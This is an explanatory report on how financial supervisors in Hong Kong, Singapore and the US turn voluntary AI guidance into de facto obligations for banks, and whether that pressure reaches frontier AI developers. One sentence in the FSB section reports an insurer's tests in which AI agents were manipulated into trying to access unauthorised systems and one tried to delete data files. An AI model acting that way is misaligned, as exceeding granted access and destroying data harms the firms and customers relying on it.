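# How financial supervisors turn voluntary AI guidelines into obligations, and whether this binds frontier AI developers

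## Voluntary AI guidelines and the duties financial firms already have

Financial supervision is the continuing oversight of banks, insurers, brokers and fund managers by the public authorities that license them. Since the late 2010s, many of these authorities have published guidance on how these firms should use artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it creates no legal obligation. It gains force from older laws that require financial firms, in broad terms, to control their risks, treat customers fairly and run themselves competently, and that leave the supervisor to judge whether they do. The companies that build the most capable AI models have made their own voluntary safety promises, but whether financial supervision can give those promises any force is a newer and less settled question.

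### A guideline in Hong Kong

In the third quarter of 2019, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which licenses and oversees the territory's banks, surveyed them about AI. Many were adopting it or planning to, and its use was spreading from chatbots and marketing to fraud detection and risk management. The HKMA then sent banks two circulars, HKMA's *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 1 November and another on consumer protection (HKMA, 2019) on 5 November. The consumer-protection principles, which HKMA (2024) restated, include one on explainability. A bank should ensure an "appropriate level of explainability" for its models, with "no black-box excuse", and should itself be able to understand them.

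A Hong Kong bank might score loan applicants with a neural network, a model that learns its internal weights from past data. The network predicts defaults better than the old scorecard, but nobody at the bank can explain why it rejected a particular applicant. The Banking Ordinance, the statute under which the bank is licensed, has no section on explainable models, and the bank could leave the network as it is without breaking any rule that mentions AI. It still has good reason to act, perhaps by adding a tool that ranks the factors behind each refusal or by returning to the scorecard.

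HKMA's *Supervisory Policy Manual* (2024) gives that reason. It says that failure to follow a guideline, "whether statutory or non-statutory", may "call into question" whether a bank still meets the minimum criteria for its licence. The passage concerns the manual's guidelines, and the 2019 texts were issued as circulars, so applying it to them takes a small inference, which a compliance officer would probably make. Tech Wire Asia's *HKMA provides guidance to banks contemplating use of AI applications* similarly quotes Raymond Chan, the HKMA's executive director for banking supervision, as saying that banks are "expected to take these principles into account".

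The HKMA is very unlikely to close a bank over one opaque credit model. But the bank needs the authority's good opinion for many smaller things, and if it is known to depart from published principles, it is likely to face questions that take up management time. The explainability principle is therefore a de facto obligation in the sense used in this report, because no law compels the bank to follow it but ignoring it would cause the bank problems with its supervisor. Outsiders can't easily establish how many banks changed their models because of the 2019 circulars, or how many models they changed, since supervisors usually keep their inspections confidential.

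### Rules, general duties and guidelines

A binding rule requires a specific act, which a firm either performs or does not. For example, online-only banks in Hong Kong must belong to the deposit protection scheme, according to *Virtual Bank Authorisation*, a note by the law firm Charltons.

A general duty is just as binding but more broadly worded. The Seventh Schedule to the Banking Ordinance sets the minimum criteria for a licence, including that a bank keep adequate systems of control. The word "adequate" does not specify what a bank must do about a neural network. The HKMA interprets the criteria in the first instance and, as Charltons notes, publishes its interpretation in a separate text.

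A guideline, such as the explainability principle, describes good practice and creates no legal obligation by itself. The distinction is less clear in Hong Kong, where some guidelines have a basis in statute. A bank that departs from one of those may contravene the Ordinance directly, according to the HKMA manual. A non-statutory guideline takes effect only through the licensing criteria. Supervisory expectations link guidelines to duties. They are what a supervisor says it will look for when it judges whether a firm meets its general duties.

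All this depends on the unusual position of the supervisor, a public authority that licenses, examines and can sanction firms in one sector. A bank's supervisor admitted it to the market, and its staff return to inspect the bank's records, systems and people (an examination). The supervisor also has discretion over what the bank wants next, such as consent to a merger or to the appointment of a new chief executive. A court, by contrast, rules only on disputes that somebody brings to it and is then usually finished with the parties, while a prosecutor has to identify an offence and prove it.

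In an ordinary examination, the burden of persuasion is also on the bank. Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, describe supervisors as requiring "assurance" that firms understand their risks and have proper controls over them. The bank therefore has to show that its network is in order, and the examiner can remain unconvinced without proving that anything is wrong. This changes if the supervisor seeks a formal penalty, which a bank can usually contest in court, but supervisors exert much of their influence without going that far.

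General duties vary by country and sector, but nearly all that matter for AI concern internal control, conduct or governance. Internal control duties require a firm to know and contain its risks. For AI, this largely means model risk management, which involves keeping an inventory of the models a firm relies on, testing and monitoring them, and having them independently reviewed. Conduct duties cover how a firm treats its customers and behaves in markets. Governance duties require directors and senior managers to be competent to run the firm and hold them accountable for what it does. The opaque loan network causes problems under all three, because the bank's reviewers cannot check reasoning they cannot follow, the refused applicant gets no usable explanation, and the board is accountable for decisions that nobody at the bank can explain.

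### Why most authorities chose guidelines

Crisanto and colleagues wrote their survey for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that helps supervisors put policy into practice. It describes the position at the end of 2024, focusing particularly on newer guidance from Brazil, China, the European Union, Qatar, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most financial authorities had issued no separate regulations on AI. Some had published high-level principles that repeated themes from their countries' general AI policies, others had clarified how existing financial regulation applied to AI, and only a few had written AI-specific regulations. Crisanto and colleagues also cite an OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions from early 2024, in which most respondents had no plans for new regulation of AI in finance.

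Crisanto and colleagues explain this by the overlap between AI guidance and existing regulation. Reliability, accountability, transparency and fairness recur throughout AI guidance, and existing regulations on governance, risk management and consumer protection broadly cover the same ground. The risks were mostly familiar too: a bad credit model loses money or treats people unfairly whether or not it uses machine learning. Many authorities also prefer technology-neutral regulation, which applies in the same way whatever tool a firm uses. Crisanto and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, as what "may be the reason", and they infer the motive from the pattern. The HKMA stated its own motive more directly. In remarks reported by Tech Wire Asia, Chan said its principles were high-level because overly prescriptive or rigid requirements might inhibit the development of the technology.

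Guidelines have two practical advantages over binding rules. A binding rule on AI needs a definition of AI, but no definition was globally accepted, and broad ones risked covering basic statistical models that financial firms had used for many years. Guidelines are also easy to extend. When the HKMA turned to generative AI, which produces text or images, it largely kept its 2019 principles and added to them, for instance by asking firms to let customers opt out, as the South China Morning Post reported.

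This choice leaves the rules vague where AI differs from older tools. Crisanto and colleagues list areas where authorities might need to clarify, revise or add to their regulations, including the role of human intervention, the expertise a firm must have, and how to judge techniques for explaining models. Their last item, the most relevant to AI developers, is financial firms' reliance on a few large technology companies for much of their cloud computing and AI. This reliance strengthens the case for supervising those companies directly. Some jurisdictions had begun to do so, but the usual approach was still to leave each financial firm to manage the risk from its own suppliers.

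In late 2026 the leading international guidelines on AI in finance were still voluntary. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, opened a consultation on them in June and published its final report on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the report sets out 12 practices, four on firm-wide governance and eight on managing AI from selection through use. After the consultation the FSB added material on agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), documentation, transparency and suppliers. The report illustrates the risks of agents with a case study of a large life insurer, which found during testing that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems the agents were not authorised to use, and that one agent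 tried to delete data files.

The FSB's June consultation text, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), disclaims legal force. It calls the practices a "menu" and denies any intention to establish an international standard or prescribe an approach, though boards and senior managers are "strongly encouraged" to refer to them. The practice on explainability describes what financial institutions do, in the present tense, without "must" or "should".

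The FSB's position is less strict than "no black-box excuse" suggests. It treats explainability as a matter of degree, and values it because it helps people check a model's logic, comply with the law and establish accountability. Some opacity may be justified in a fraud detector that predicts well, while a model that weighs heavily in lending or insurance decisions may need more explanation. If a firm cannot get enough explanation, it can add controls such as tighter limits on use, comparison with a rival model, stress tests or closer human review. If too much risk remains, the firm considers a more explainable system or one without AI, even if it performs less well. The Hong Kong bank could therefore perhaps keep its network if it could show an examiner the controls it had used to compensate for the lack of explanation.

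Lawyers and trade bodies expect voluntary practices to drift towards requirements, despite the disclaimers. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) calls the practices "likely to influence supervisory practice" and advises financial firms to compare their own governance with them and keep a central inventory of their AI. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, asked in its consultation reply that authorities not turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements (GFMA, 2026). Both responses are predictions from parties with services to sell or costs to avoid, and neither shows that any supervisor has yet held a firm to the FSB's text.

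### From the bank to the developer

The FSB wrote for firms that use AI. In this report, "developers" are the companies that train the underlying models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and "frontier models" are their most capable general-purpose systems. Developers have published frontier safety commitments, in which they promise, for example, to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, to secure it against theft, or to withhold it if its risks are too great. Like the guidelines above, these commitments describe good practice and do not by themselves have the force of a statute. But each developer writes its own commitments and can usually revise them.

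Most AI developers are not supervised financial firms. They have no banking licence that breaking a promise could put at risk, and no bank examiner asks about their safety tests each year. Financial supervision can put pressure on them only indirectly, through financial firms that buy their models or through securities law, which governs what companies tell investors.

Suppose the Hong Kong bank's network is a frontier model that the bank rents from a developer. The process starts with the guideline that banks should understand their models. The supervisor links this guideline to a general duty by treating an unexplained model as evidence of inadequate controls or poor governance. This is an interpretation of the duty, and a court may reject it if the supervisor reads more into the duty than the law supports.

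In an examination, supervisors then apply the general expectation to a particular bank's model. Examiners have relied heavily on what banks tell them, and some authorities want to check the models directly. In Project Noor, which the FSB describes, the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements is working with the HKMA, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi Central Bank on a prototype that would let supervisors check the transparency and robustness of a bank's models. If the bank's answers are poor, the supervisor imposes a sanction, which can range from a private instruction to fix the problem to a public penalty or, in the most serious cases, the loss of its licence. Up to this point, the whole burden falls on the bank.

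Some of that burden passes to suppliers. A bank remains responsible for the risk of relying on an outside company, known as third-party risk, so it has a reason to ask the developer for test results, documentation and warning of changes. Whether it gets them depends on its bargaining power with a handful of large suppliers. Under the FSB's text, a bank that cannot get information from a supplier may use its own compensating controls instead, which is easier than pressing the developer. Even full disclosure might not explain a model's outputs, because the FSB notes that for some models neither the developer nor the user may understand how inputs become outputs.

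The investor route does not involve the bank. A developer that raises money from investors has a general duty not to mislead them, and that duty can cover a safety promise. A securities regulator, or a court hearing investors' claims, applies the duty to what the developer itself chose to say, so the developer remains free to promise less.

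## How a guideline is attached to a legal duty

To give a guideline force, a supervisor has to connect it to a duty the firm already has or something the firm wants. Supervisors usually do this in only a sentence or two. They may present the guideline as their reading of an existing duty, include compliance with it in their assessment of the firm, or promise not to act against firms that follow it. In some countries, a statute also lets them demand a correction plan from a firm that falls short. The wording affects what the supervisor has to prove and what the firm could lose.

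### Four forms of attachment

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and also supervises its banks, insurers, brokers and fund managers. Its guidance on money laundering for capital markets firms clarifies what it expects under existing requirements, with case studies from its own inspections. The guidance "does not impose any additional legal requirements", according to *MAS issues new “Guidance to Capital Markets Intermediaries on Enhancing AML/CFT Frameworks and Controls”*, a note by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. But if a firm ignores the guidance and inspectors later find weak controls, MAS can act under the existing requirements, and the firm will struggle to argue that it did not know how MAS interpreted them.

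The link to a duty can be looser than this. In its *Guidelines on Corporate Governance* (2021), MAS refers certain financial holding companies to a statute and its regulations, and tells them they "should read the Guidelines in conjunction with the provisions of those legislations". The companies have to work out which provisions the guidelines help to explain.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) uses a different formula, which ties its guidelines to its assessment of the firm. In its *Technology Risk Management Guidelines* (2021), which cover the security and resilience of computer systems, MAS says it will consider "the degree of observance with the spirit of the Guidelines" when it supervises a firm. WongPartnership's *MAS Releases Revised Technology Risk Management Guidelines*, another law firm's note, confirms that the guidelines are not legally binding but that observance counts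 in MAS's risk assessment. MAS can therefore lower its assessment of a firm without identifying any duty the firm has broken, and a worse assessment generally brings closer supervision. Because MAS looks at the "spirit" of the guidelines, a firm may be able to depart from their wording if it achieves the same purpose by other means, but a firm that follows every item without achieving the purpose can't count on credit for it. The HKMA's link to the licensing criteria goes further, since it puts a bank's fitness to stay in business at issue as well as its risk rating.

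Some supervisors protect firms that follow their guidance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), for example, commits not to take action over conduct that it considers in line with its current guidance. This gives a firm a reason to follow guidance even where its lawyers think the law demands less, because a firm that departs from the guidance has to defend its own reading of the law. Protection from the supervisor doesn't necessarily extend to disputes with customers. MAS warns that its technology guidelines "should not be regarded as a statement of the standard of care" that firms owe their customers. If a customer loses money in an outage, neither side can therefore prove its case on negligence just by showing whether the bank followed the guidelines.

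A supervisor can attach a guideline to a legal duty most directly by demanding a correction plan. US federal law lets bank agencies demand a plan from a bank that fails to meet certain standards, even if the agency issued those standards as guidelines. In Singapore, MAS can reach a similar result in two steps. If it is not satisfied with how a firm observes a guideline, it "may require the institution to take additional measures to address the deficiencies noted", according to Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*. MAS can also issue directives, which impose legal requirements on a single firm. A directive that repeats part of a guideline would bind the firm that receives it, though the guideline would remain non-binding.

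### Singapore from 2018 to the draft guidelines

How binding a MAS document is depends on its type. Notices impose legal requirements on a whole class of firms, and directives impose them on a single firm. Guidelines are less binding than either. Baker McKenzie explain that a firm that contravenes a guideline commits no criminal offence and incurs no civil penalty, although MAS may view the firm less favourably. For AI in finance, MAS has so far chosen to issue principles and guidelines, and has made them steadily more detailed.

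It began in 2018 with 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (the FEAT principles), according to the law firm Linklaters in *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. Principles this general give an examiner little to check. A bank can sincerely agree that its lending model should be fair and still have no list of the models it uses, no record of who approved them and no test for unfair results.

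In 2024 MAS reviewed how major banks were managing the risks of their AI models and published the practices it had observed. It had also drawn the examples in its money-laundering guidance from inspections. A supervisor that has seen several banks keep an inventory of their AI can more easily present this as ordinary good management, and a bank without an inventory will find it harder to argue that keeping one is impractical. But practices that suit a large bank with a department of model reviewers may not suit a fund manager with 30 staff.

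On 13 November 2025 MAS proposed Guidelines on AI Risk Management and invited comments until 31 January 2026. MAS called the contents its "supervisory expectations" in its announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). They covered the oversight of AI risk, the systems and policies for managing it, controls over an AI system's life cycle, and the skills and capacity a firm needs. MAS intended the guidelines to complement the FEAT principles, according to Baker McKenzie's client note on the draft, *Singapore*.

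The draft gave an examiner much more to check. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that it covered board-level governance, firm-wide inventories, risk assessments, and controls running from data management to testing and human oversight. Firms would rate the materiality of each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it. A firm whose overall AI risk was material would set up a cross-functional committee to oversee it.

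Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* called the draft generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, but described "detailed controls which [financial institutions] must adopt". "Must" overstates the law, because contravening a guideline is not an offence, but it probably reflects the advice that clients received. Linklaters also expected "major compliance uplift exercises", meaning that firms would have to spend heavily to bring their systems up to the new expectations.

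### What the industry objected to

The most detailed objections came from ASIFMA (2026), the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, which has about 150 members, including banks, asset managers and law firms. It supported the overall approach but disputed many of the details. Its main complaint was that the draft applied too many of the same governance measures to every use of AI, so an internal anomaly detector or IT helpdesk bot might need measures meant for a tool that affects clients.

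For example, ASIFMA said an inventory of every use case, model, system and supplier feature could create "immense operational burden" and discourage firms from adopting new tools. It was also unclear whether a firm running ten AI agents on one underlying system would have to record one item or ten. ASIFMA proposed full entries for higher-risk uses and shorter ones for the rest, and wanted firms to be able to keep the inventory at a global or regional head office.

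ASIFMA opposed the new committee for a similar reason. Most firms already had risk or cybersecurity committees that could oversee AI, and many international groups developed their AI centrally. A separate Singapore committee could repeat a global committee's work with less expertise.

Most ASIFMA members also objected to using complexity as a main measure of risk. They argued that a simple model that decides whether clients get a service can do serious harm, while a sophisticated internal tool may do very little. This is a good argument against ranking models by complexity alone, but a weaker one for ignoring complexity, because reviewers find it harder to spot errors in a complex model, so errors may last longer. ASIFMA partly accepted this, since it was willing to treat a model's technical characteristics as a secondary factor.

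ASIFMA also asked when MAS would expect a "kill switch", an immediate way to disable a system, because some system designs may not allow one. It considered it unrealistic to expect firms to reproduce a model's results and suggested that they keep auditable records of their methods instead. It also wanted firms to be able to deploy a small pilot before they had finished evaluating and testing it, which would have loosened the controls considerably. That could be reasonable for a tool that summarises meeting notes, but it is much harder to justify for a model that refuses loans.

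ASIFMA's letter also suggests that firms do not feel free to ignore MAS guidelines, since they would otherwise have little reason to negotiate over the wording. ASIFMA worried that the wording of two passages "may be interpreted as strict requirements", and asked for checklists and templates that firms could use to confirm their "compliance readiness".

The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers with US$54.3 trillion in assets, made a more basic objection in its *Consultation Paper on Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), arguing that MAS did not need AI guidelines of this kind. It said that fund managers already had to give investors accurate information and keep their operations secure and resilient, whether or not they used AI, and that detailed guidance aimed at one technology would have a "chilling effect" on innovation. The institute wanted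 MAS to continue developing reference material with the industry, and to wait first for the results of international work by securities regulators.

The institute agrees with the guidelines' premise that general duties already cover AI, but sees no reason to spell those duties out if they are adaptable enough. A fund manager then has to guess what an examiner will consider adequate, and examiners may disagree. Written expectations reduce that uncertainty but leave less flexibility. The letter gives no evidence of how large the chilling effect would be. Both trade bodies represent firms that would bear the costs, whereas MAS had no comparable stake in keeping those costs low.

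### What MAS issued in October 2026

MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Benicia Tan's Business Times article *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (2026). MAS told the press that respondents had expressed "strong support" for a principles-based approach in proportion to risk. That broadly matches ASIFMA's letter, but the Investment Company Institute had asked MAS not to create the guidelines.

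The clearest change was to the timetable. MAS had proposed a single transition period of 12 months. ASIFMA's members could accept this if MAS supplied templates and checklists, but they asked MAS to consider a longer or phased schedule, particularly for inventories, life cycle controls and suppliers. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the final text says firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capabilities from 7 October 2028. Firms therefore gained a year for the most technical work, but probably not for the inventory, which the draft grouped with risk management systems.

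The industry got less of what it wanted on scope. ASIFMA had wanted clearer limits on which tools the guidelines covered, but MAS kept all forms of AI within them. Firms can still adapt their approach to their own risk profile, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), so a helpdesk bot shouldn't need the same controls as a lending model. Each firm will have to judge how much lighter the bot's controls can be, and may have to defend that judgment to an examiner. MAS also kept firms accountable for AI that outside suppliers develop, operate or provide, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported.

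It is less clear what happened to the proposed committee. Tan describes an expectation that boards and senior managers oversee AI risk with clear accountabilities, which a firm could perhaps meet through an existing committee. MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on AI agents, a topic on which ASIFMA had asked for more guidance.

None of the new expectations had taken effect by early December 2026, so MAS has not yet had a chance to mark a firm down for missing one. Any influence they have now comes from firms preparing for them. A bank that needs a complete inventory of its models by October 2027 has to start looking for them well before then, and can't easily wait to learn how strict MAS will be.

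### How a poor assessment can cost money

A supervisor with a poor opinion of a bank can raise its capital requirement, the minimum amount of shareholders' money and similar funding that the bank must have to absorb losses. Part of this requirement covers operational risk, which includes losses from failed systems, faulty processes and human error. Suppose a bank has S$20 billion of risk-weighted assets for operational risk and needs capital equal to 10% of them, or S$2 billion. If the supervisor applies a multiplier of 1.5, the risk-weighted assets become S$30 billion and the requirement becomes S$3 billion. The bank can't use the extra S$1 billion to support new lending or pay it out to shareholders until the supervisor removes the multiplier.

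MAS used this power against DBS Bank, the largest bank in Singapore. After repeated outages in the bank's services in 2023, MAS raised the multiplier on its operational-risk requirement. That November it also imposed a six-month pause on non-essential activities, which stopped DBS from acquiring new business ventures and making non-essential changes to its IT systems, though it could still take on new business from customers. The case did not involve AI, and MAS has binding notices on technology risk as well as guidelines, so it can't show what a guideline achieves by itself. But it shows how far MAS will go when it loses confidence in how a bank runs its technology, and a bank whose AI systems caused similar disruption would have little reason to expect gentler treatment.

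Most departures from a guideline will never come close to drawing a capital charge. A missing entry in an inventory, for example, does not stop customers from making payments. But MAS does not need to threaten a charge over each missing entry, because bank managers know that it forms an overall view of their technology and that a long list of small weaknesses will make them look worse if something goes wrong.

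### Standards that the industry writes

Even a detailed guideline leaves many decisions open. A bank that agrees it needs an AI inventory still has to decide what to record about each model, who updates the entry and when to retire it. Supervisors often leave these details to the industry, whose staff know the systems better.

In Singapore, MindForge, a consortium of 24 organisations including banks, insurers and capital markets firms, developed an AI risk management toolkit, which MAS published on 20 March 2026 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*, 2026). The toolkit covers traditional AI, generative AI and agents, and consists of a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice and a supplement of case studies. MindForge had also written a handbook for executives, which Linklaters says is meant to support implementation of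 the MAS guidelines.

The Investment Company Institute had praised MindForge as the sort of collaboration that MAS should pursue instead of guidelines. MAS now has both the collaboration and the guidelines, and MindForge's handbooks may make the guidelines harder to resist. An examiner who doubts a bank's inventory can compare it with the example in the handbooks, which other banks helped to design. A bank that belonged to the consortium will struggle to call that example unrealistic. Some firms anticipated this pressure, and ASIFMA reported that its members were divided over whether MAS should produce even an optional inventory template, "lest it becomes a prescriptive tool".

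The United States has a comparable text in the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, an industry-written standard that the US Treasury released in February 2026. The framework is voluntary, and its release created no legal duty to follow it. It can still affect an examination if a bank adopts it as internal policy. Examiners routinely check whether a bank follows its own policies. If a bank's policy is to test its models every quarter and it doesn't, it has a weakness in its controls, even if the policy came from a voluntary framework. Examiners may also treat a widely used framework as a guide to normal practice and ask a bank that departs from it to explain why.

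Britain has a more formal arrangement, in which the FCA can review and confirm guidance that a trade body has written. The FCA then treats that guidance much like its own when deciding whether to take action, which gives the trade body's members protection.

A standard is probably more workable when industry writes it. But this also lets the larger firms, which can spare staff for a consortium, describe good practice in terms of what they already do. Examiners may then measure a small insurer against a process it had no part in designing and can barely afford.

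### Human oversight of a credit model

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on applications for personal loans. A guideline calls for human oversight of important AI decisions, and the bank's policy is that a credit officer reviews every refusal. The model refuses 300 applicants a day, and the bank has assigned one officer to review them, which leaves 90 seconds for each file in a working day of seven and a half hours. Over six months the officer reviews about 37,500 refusals and reverses 11 of them. It would be hard to argue that this officer is overseeing the model.

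If the supervisor has presented the guideline as its reading of the duty to keep adequate internal controls, the bank risks a finding that it has broken that duty. The supervisor has to show that not following the guideline left this bank's controls inadequate, for example because the officer sees only the score, or because the model has refused a group of creditworthy applicants for months without anyone noticing. The bank can reply that it controls the model in other ways, such as regular back-testing (checking past predictions against what borrowers actually did) and an appeals process. That may be a good answer, because the duty concerns the adequacy of the controls as a whole. If the answer fails, the bank has broken a binding law and faces that law's penalties.

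Under MAS's formula, where observance counts in the risk assessment, the supervisor has less to prove. An examiner can look at the 90 seconds and the 11 reversals and conclude that the bank has observed the letter of the guideline but not its spirit. The bank has committed no offence and may have no formal decision to appeal against. But MAS may form a lower opinion of the bank, visit more often and ask for additional measures. A capital charge is a remote possibility if the problem is part of something much larger. This expectation does not yet apply in Singapore, because human oversight was among the life cycle controls in the draft and the final expectations on those controls apply from October 2028.

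A promise of protection would change the bank's position if refused applicants complained of unfair treatment. A competitor whose officers had enough time and information, and the authority to overrule the model, could point to the guidance and expect the supervisor to take no action. The bank with the hurried officer would have given up that easy defence to save a few salaries, and would have to defend its practice on the merits. It might still succeed, since departing from guidance does not itself prove unfairness.

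To require a statutory correction plan, the supervisor need only establish that the bank has failed to meet the standard, without finding an applicant whom the model treated badly. The bank would then have to submit a plan, which might include more officers, better information on each file and a completion date. If the bank failed to submit an acceptable plan or to carry it out, the supervisor could issue an order legally requiring the bank to do what the guideline had only recommended.

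In any of these cases, the bank could fix the problem fairly cheaply. The model could send the officer only the 40 refusals a day that are closest to the threshold or have unusual features, and the bank could check a random sample of the others separately. The officer would then have more than 11 minutes for each file. The bank would need to show that this selection did not leave out the model's worst mistakes, since a model can score an applicant far from the threshold and still be wrong.

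## Bank examination in the United States, and how its reach was narrowed in 2026

US bank examiners can usually get a weakness fixed without demanding a statutory correction plan. An examiner who doubts a bank's controls tells the bank in writing, and the bank generally acts because the same agency rates it and can later make the matter public. This informal pressure made guidance on models hard for banks to ignore. In 2026 the federal agencies chose to reduce it, while banks were extending their use of AI from credit scoring to agents.

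Three federal agencies divide the work of supervising banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises 986 institutions, mostly national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises about 2,700 state-chartered institutions. The Federal Reserve supervises the state-chartered banks that have joined it and the holding companies that own banks. The OCC and FDIC counts come from their joint rule of August 2026, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*.

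### From a question to a public order

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent settle customers' disputes over debit card payments and pay refunds. An examiner starts by asking for records, such as the agent's test results, its error log and the name of whoever approved it, and the bank has to provide them. At the largest institutions, examination is effectively continuous because the Federal Reserve keeps full-time examiners there, according to *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

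If nobody tested the agent, the examiner may conclude that the bank's controls are weak. Managers can dispute this finding before it goes into the written report. The examiner may then drop the finding, offer it as a suggestion, or issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), which goes to the bank's board.

The OCC and FDIC maintain that a bank "must take corrective action" in response to an MRA, but accept that failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. They trace their authority to issue MRAs to their general powers of inspection, and note that examiners were already writing them in 1951, before Congress gave the agencies full enforcement powers. *Bank Supervision*, a commentary on the rule from the think tank American Action Forum, calls MRAs "nonbinding but influential".

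Some of that influence comes from ratings. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* explains that CAMELS ratings cover capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score a bank on each and then give it a composite score. An MRA about an untested agent would most naturally count against the management score. A poor composite score can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and hold up its plans to merge or expand. The scores are confidential, so a bank can be under considerable pressure without its customers or investors knowing.

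If the bank still does not act, the agency can order it to stop an unsafe or unsound practice under section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, the main US statute on bank enforcement. It can also fine a bank that recklessly engaged in such a practice, if the practice caused more than a minimal loss, brought the bank a gain or was part of a pattern of misconduct. The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance. These orders are generally public, and a bank can contest them at a hearing and then in court. The OCC (2026) said in a summary of its revised enforcement manual that it would generally give a bank the chance to fix a problem first, though it kept the right to act at any time.

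### How SR 11-7 came to work like a rule

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk management, covering how banks should build, test, independently validate and govern their models. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance was not formally binding, and the Federal Reserve told GAO that such letters only made its supervisory views transparent.

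The letter used firmer wording than that, saying "all banks should ensure" that their internal policies were consistent with its principles and supervisory expectations. A bank that followed this advice wrote the principles into its own policy, so an examiner could hold the bank to them without having to argue that SR 11-7 was law.

The OCC also gave its examiners a handbook booklet on model risk management. In 2025 it clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). Some banks or examiners had probably been treating annual validation as compulsory, since the OCC would otherwise have had little reason to issue the clarification.

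In 2019, GAO considered whether SR 11-7 fell under the Congressional Review Act, after Senator Thom Tillis raised the question. This 1996 law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and the Federal Reserve had never sent SR 11-7. GAO accepted that the guidance was nonbinding but decided that it was still a rule under the Act. Banks rely on models to approve loans and work out how much capital they need, and GAO reasoned that guidance on those models could lead banks to change their internal operations and therefore had a "substantial impact" on them.

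GAO decided only that Congress had a right to review SR 11-7, not that banks had to obey it. The American Banker column *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* therefore goes too far when it takes this decision to mean that SR 11-7 carried "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label". But GAO's account of how nonbinding guidance changes a bank's behaviour comes close to describing a de facto obligation.

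### The limits of 2021 and April 2026

In 2021 the federal banking agencies adopted rules on the role of guidance. Under the OCC's version, examiners may not issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) for "non-compliance" with guidance, and the agency may not base an enforcement action on it. Examiners may still refer to guidance for examples of safe and sound conduct.

In 2022 an examiner could not write that a bank had failed to comply with SR 11-7. But this exception allowed the examiner to write that the bank had not tested its credit model, that this exposed it to bad loans, and that SR 11-7 described suitable tests. Either criticism would have required much the same work from the bank, so the 2021 rules probably changed how examiners worded MRAs more than what they asked banks to do.

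On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. They went further than in 2021 by stating in the guidance itself that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew the handbook booklet that instructed its examiners on models.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the agencies considered too "novel and rapidly evolving". It does cover a neural network that scores loan applicants, a kind of model banks have used for years, because the network is a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates. It does not cover an agent that pays refunds, so banks lack guidance for the kind of AI they understand least. The agencies said they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including these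 newer systems.

The American Banker column approves of removing a framework that did not suit large language models, but objects that the agencies did not replace it. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its generative AI. They can, because a bank's general duty to operate safely also covers new technology. The exclusion could even make examinations less predictable, because there is no published text to go by. But four months later, the OCC and FDIC limited what examiners can do about a poor answer.

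### The OCC and FDIC's new tests

Congress has never defined "unsafe or unsound practice". Courts have often used a description that John Horne, who then chaired the federal agency for savings institutions, gave to Congress in 1966. Under the Horne standard, a practice is unsafe or unsound if it is contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and its "possible consequences", if it continues, are abnormal risk, loss or damage to the bank, its shareholders or the deposit insurance funds.

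The OCC and FDIC proposed their own definition of an unsafe or unsound practice in October 2025 and issued the final rule on 27 August 2026, which took effect on 2 November. They kept Horne's requirement of imprudence but changed the rest. An imprudent practice is now unsafe or unsound only if it has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if continued, is "likely" to materially harm it or to present a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund. Financial condition means capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Damage to a bank's reputation does not count unless it affects one of these.

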